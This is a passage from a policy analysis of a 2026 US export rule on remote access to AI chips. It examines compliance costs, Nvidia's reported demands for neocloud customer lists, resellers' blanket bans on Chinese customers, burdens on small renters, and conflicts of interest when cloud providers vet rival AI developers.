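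Some of the first reactions concerned how the government wrote the rule. Stan quoted a fellow at the Council on Foreign Relations as saying, "I have never seen a BIS rule that was not written by BIS." Companies will take their questions to BIS, whose staff may not know what the rule's drafters meant. A week before the rule came out, *Mind the Gap* (Powers, 2026) warned that the Commerce Department was stressing enforcement and talking less with industry, which made compliance more burdensome. When officials don't explain a rule, each company has to pay its own lawyers to interpret it. A large cloud provider already employs such lawyers, but a small neocloud may have to hire a law firm.

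The investment bank Jefferies estimates that the rule could reduce Nvidia's data center revenue by $44 billion to $62 billion next year, according to Faisal (2026), in *Nvidia Now Demands Customer Lists From Neoclouds Before Handing Over GPUs*. Those lost sales would likely far exceed what the industry spends on checking documents. Between November 13 and the end of the month, shares in the neoclouds Nebius and CoreWeave also fell, by 26.7 percent and 19.9 percent respectively, though some of the decline may reflect Jensen Huang's resignation or fears of a chip glut rather than the rule.

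Foreign governments may have to pay as well. The Bureau says it will watch for countries that tolerate evasion and could respond with import restrictions or tighter limits on chips. Malaysia might therefore inspect data centers at its own taxpayers' expense to enforce an American rule.

### Nvidia and the neoclouds' customer lists

The rule requires chip exporters as well as data centers to investigate their customers, and Nvidia's chips are the ones most neoclouds want. In late November 2026, The Information reported that Nvidia now requires neoclouds to hand over lists of their customers, with each customer's capacity needs, before it allocates any chips. Faisal, who summarizes the report, says that Nvidia declined to comment and hasn't published the requirement. The claim therefore rests on one outlet's reporting, but it fits what others have reported about Nvidia this year:

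- In July, Nvidia more than halved its list of Asian customers cleared to buy AI chips, according to Constantin (2026), in *Nvidia builds a white list*.
- Cloud providers in Southeast Asia must reportedly join a monitoring program to become official Nvidia partners (Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia tightens tracking of AI GPUs in Southeast Asia*).
- Nvidia reportedly told cloud providers to lease its chips only to customers it had approved. It denied pausing the initiative involved after a reported backlash from partners (Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia denies pausing AI cloud commitments initiative after reported partner backlash*).

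Nvidia may have motives besides complying with export law. Nvidia can reportedly take back chips if a neocloud's data center falls behind schedule, which has nothing to do with China. A customer list would help Nvidia judge whether a neocloud has real demand or is hoarding chips. The Information's *Unpacking the Mystery of Getting Chip Allocation From Nvidia* adds that Huang has always watched closely how the company divides chips among its cloud customers, and that this will matter more if there is a glut next year.

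Even before the remote access rule, Nvidia had limited how much business its customers could do with Chinese companies, but reports describe the limit differently. Faisal writes that Nvidia wouldn't sell to anyone renting more than half of its chip capacity to Chinese firms. *Nvidia targets China's AI workarounds by imposing strict limits* (Udinmwen, 2026) describes a requirement that at least 51 percent of revenue come from elsewhere. A neocloud that rents its older, cheaper chips to Chinese companies could commit 60 percent of its capacity to them but earn only 45 percent of its revenue from them, so it would fail the capacity test but pass the revenue test.

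The companies that resell Nvidia's chips have gone much further. *Nvidia sellers reportedly bar neoclouds from renting to Chinese firms* (Stan, 2026), citing CNBC, reports that they told neoclouds they won't supply chips to any neocloud that rents *any* capacity to Chinese firms. The law allows such rentals, though large ones need a license, so the ban excludes many lawful customers, as Hamdani's theory predicts. A seller could be penalized if a neocloud breaks the law, but doesn't share the neocloud's income from Chinese customers. The seller also loses very little by refusing a neocloud if other buyers are waiting. A total ban is also easier to apply than the legal limit.

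A Chinese-owned startup in Singapore that rents 16 of Nvidia's B300 chips pays about $1 million a year at the recent rate of $7.19 an hour per chip. A neocloud that needs $100 million worth of new chips will drop that customer to get them, even if the rental is legal.

### Who ends up paying

A check that costs the same for every customer burdens small customers most. The table assumes the $10,000 check from the earlier example and the B300 rate of $7.19 an hour.

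| Rental | Total rent | Cost of the check as a share of rent |
|---|---|---|
| 8 chips for one month | $42,000 | 24% |
| 64 chips for three months | $1 million | 1% |
| 1,000 chips for one year | $63 million | 0.02% |

If the provider passes on the full cost, a university group that needs eight chips for a month pays almost a quarter more. A high threshold would normally protect small customers from an expensive check, but the chip sellers' total ban removes much of that protection because a neocloud has to know who owns even its smallest customer.

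Part of the burden of enforcement on resellers is that they may have to name their customers to satisfy a provider, which could then offer those customers a better price directly. Neoclouds take the same risk when they give their customer lists to a supplier.

Governments can save money by hiring few licensing officers, but applicants then pay for the delay. If 1,000 B300s sit idle for 90 days while officials consider an application, the provider loses about $15.5 million in rent. That would pay for 1,550 checks at $10,000 each. The provider can avoid most of this loss by renting the chips to somebody else, which gives it another reason to turn away a customer who needs a license.

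Some customers may even gain. Faisal reports that the hourly rate for a B300 fell by about 7 percent in a month, and that thousands of B300s bought for data centers that Chinese companies were going to rent are now for sale. About half of that month preceded the rule, so other causes probably contributed. But if Chinese demand falls and the chips remain abroad, other customers will pay less to rent them. At the new rate, a British startup that rents 100 B300s for a year saves about $470,000, far more than the cost of an ownership check. Much of the cost of the rule would then fall on neoclouds and Chinese customers.

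### Clouds that would vet their rivals

Microsoft, Amazon and Google rent chips to AI developers and also build AI models. Microsoft has invested in OpenAI, and Amazon and Google have invested in Anthropic. Many developers depend on free computing credits from large cloud providers. If the law made these three companies vet AI developers, they would often be judging a competitor or a business they partly own.

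For the training reports in the 2024 proposal, a foreign developer such as France's Mistral would have had to tell its American cloud provider when it planned to train its next model and how much computing power it would use. That information would help a rival decide when to release its own model. In January 2025, staff at the Federal Trade Commission warned that investments in AI developers could also give cloud companies access to sensitive technical and business information. They described this as a potential effect and didn't accuse any of the companies of misusing such information.

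A cloud provider could also apply the rules unevenly. It might accept a short letter about the investors in a developer it partly owns, but demand months of documents from that developer's competitor. The risk of losing the competitor's rent gives the provider some reason to be fair, but less reason when its own researchers want the chips.

One solution is to keep the sensitive answers from cloud companies. Allison and Triolo suggest that developers report to their own governments, which would share selected information with each other. Cloud companies would then only confirm that a developer had filed its report, and possibly the number of chips and hours. An outside reviewer could handle any refusal that affects a competitor. These arrangements would move some of the cost from cloud companies to governments, but also make the checks more credible.

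Nvidia has a similar conflict of interest. The Information's *Nvidia Has Put More Than $170 Billion on the Line for Neoclouds* compares the company to a central bank. Faisal's figure is much smaller, at up to $32 billion, but it covers only potential purchasing commitments, which also depend on Nvidia's approval. If Nvidia found a forbidden customer at a neocloud it had backed, it could lose its own money by cutting off that neocloud's chips. It would lose much less by cutting off a neocloud it hadn't backed.

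An independent neocloud that doesn't build models has less reason to favor one developer over another, but it also has less money for lawyers and ownership databases. If compliance costs drive such companies out of the market, more AI developers will have to rent from clouds that compete with them.
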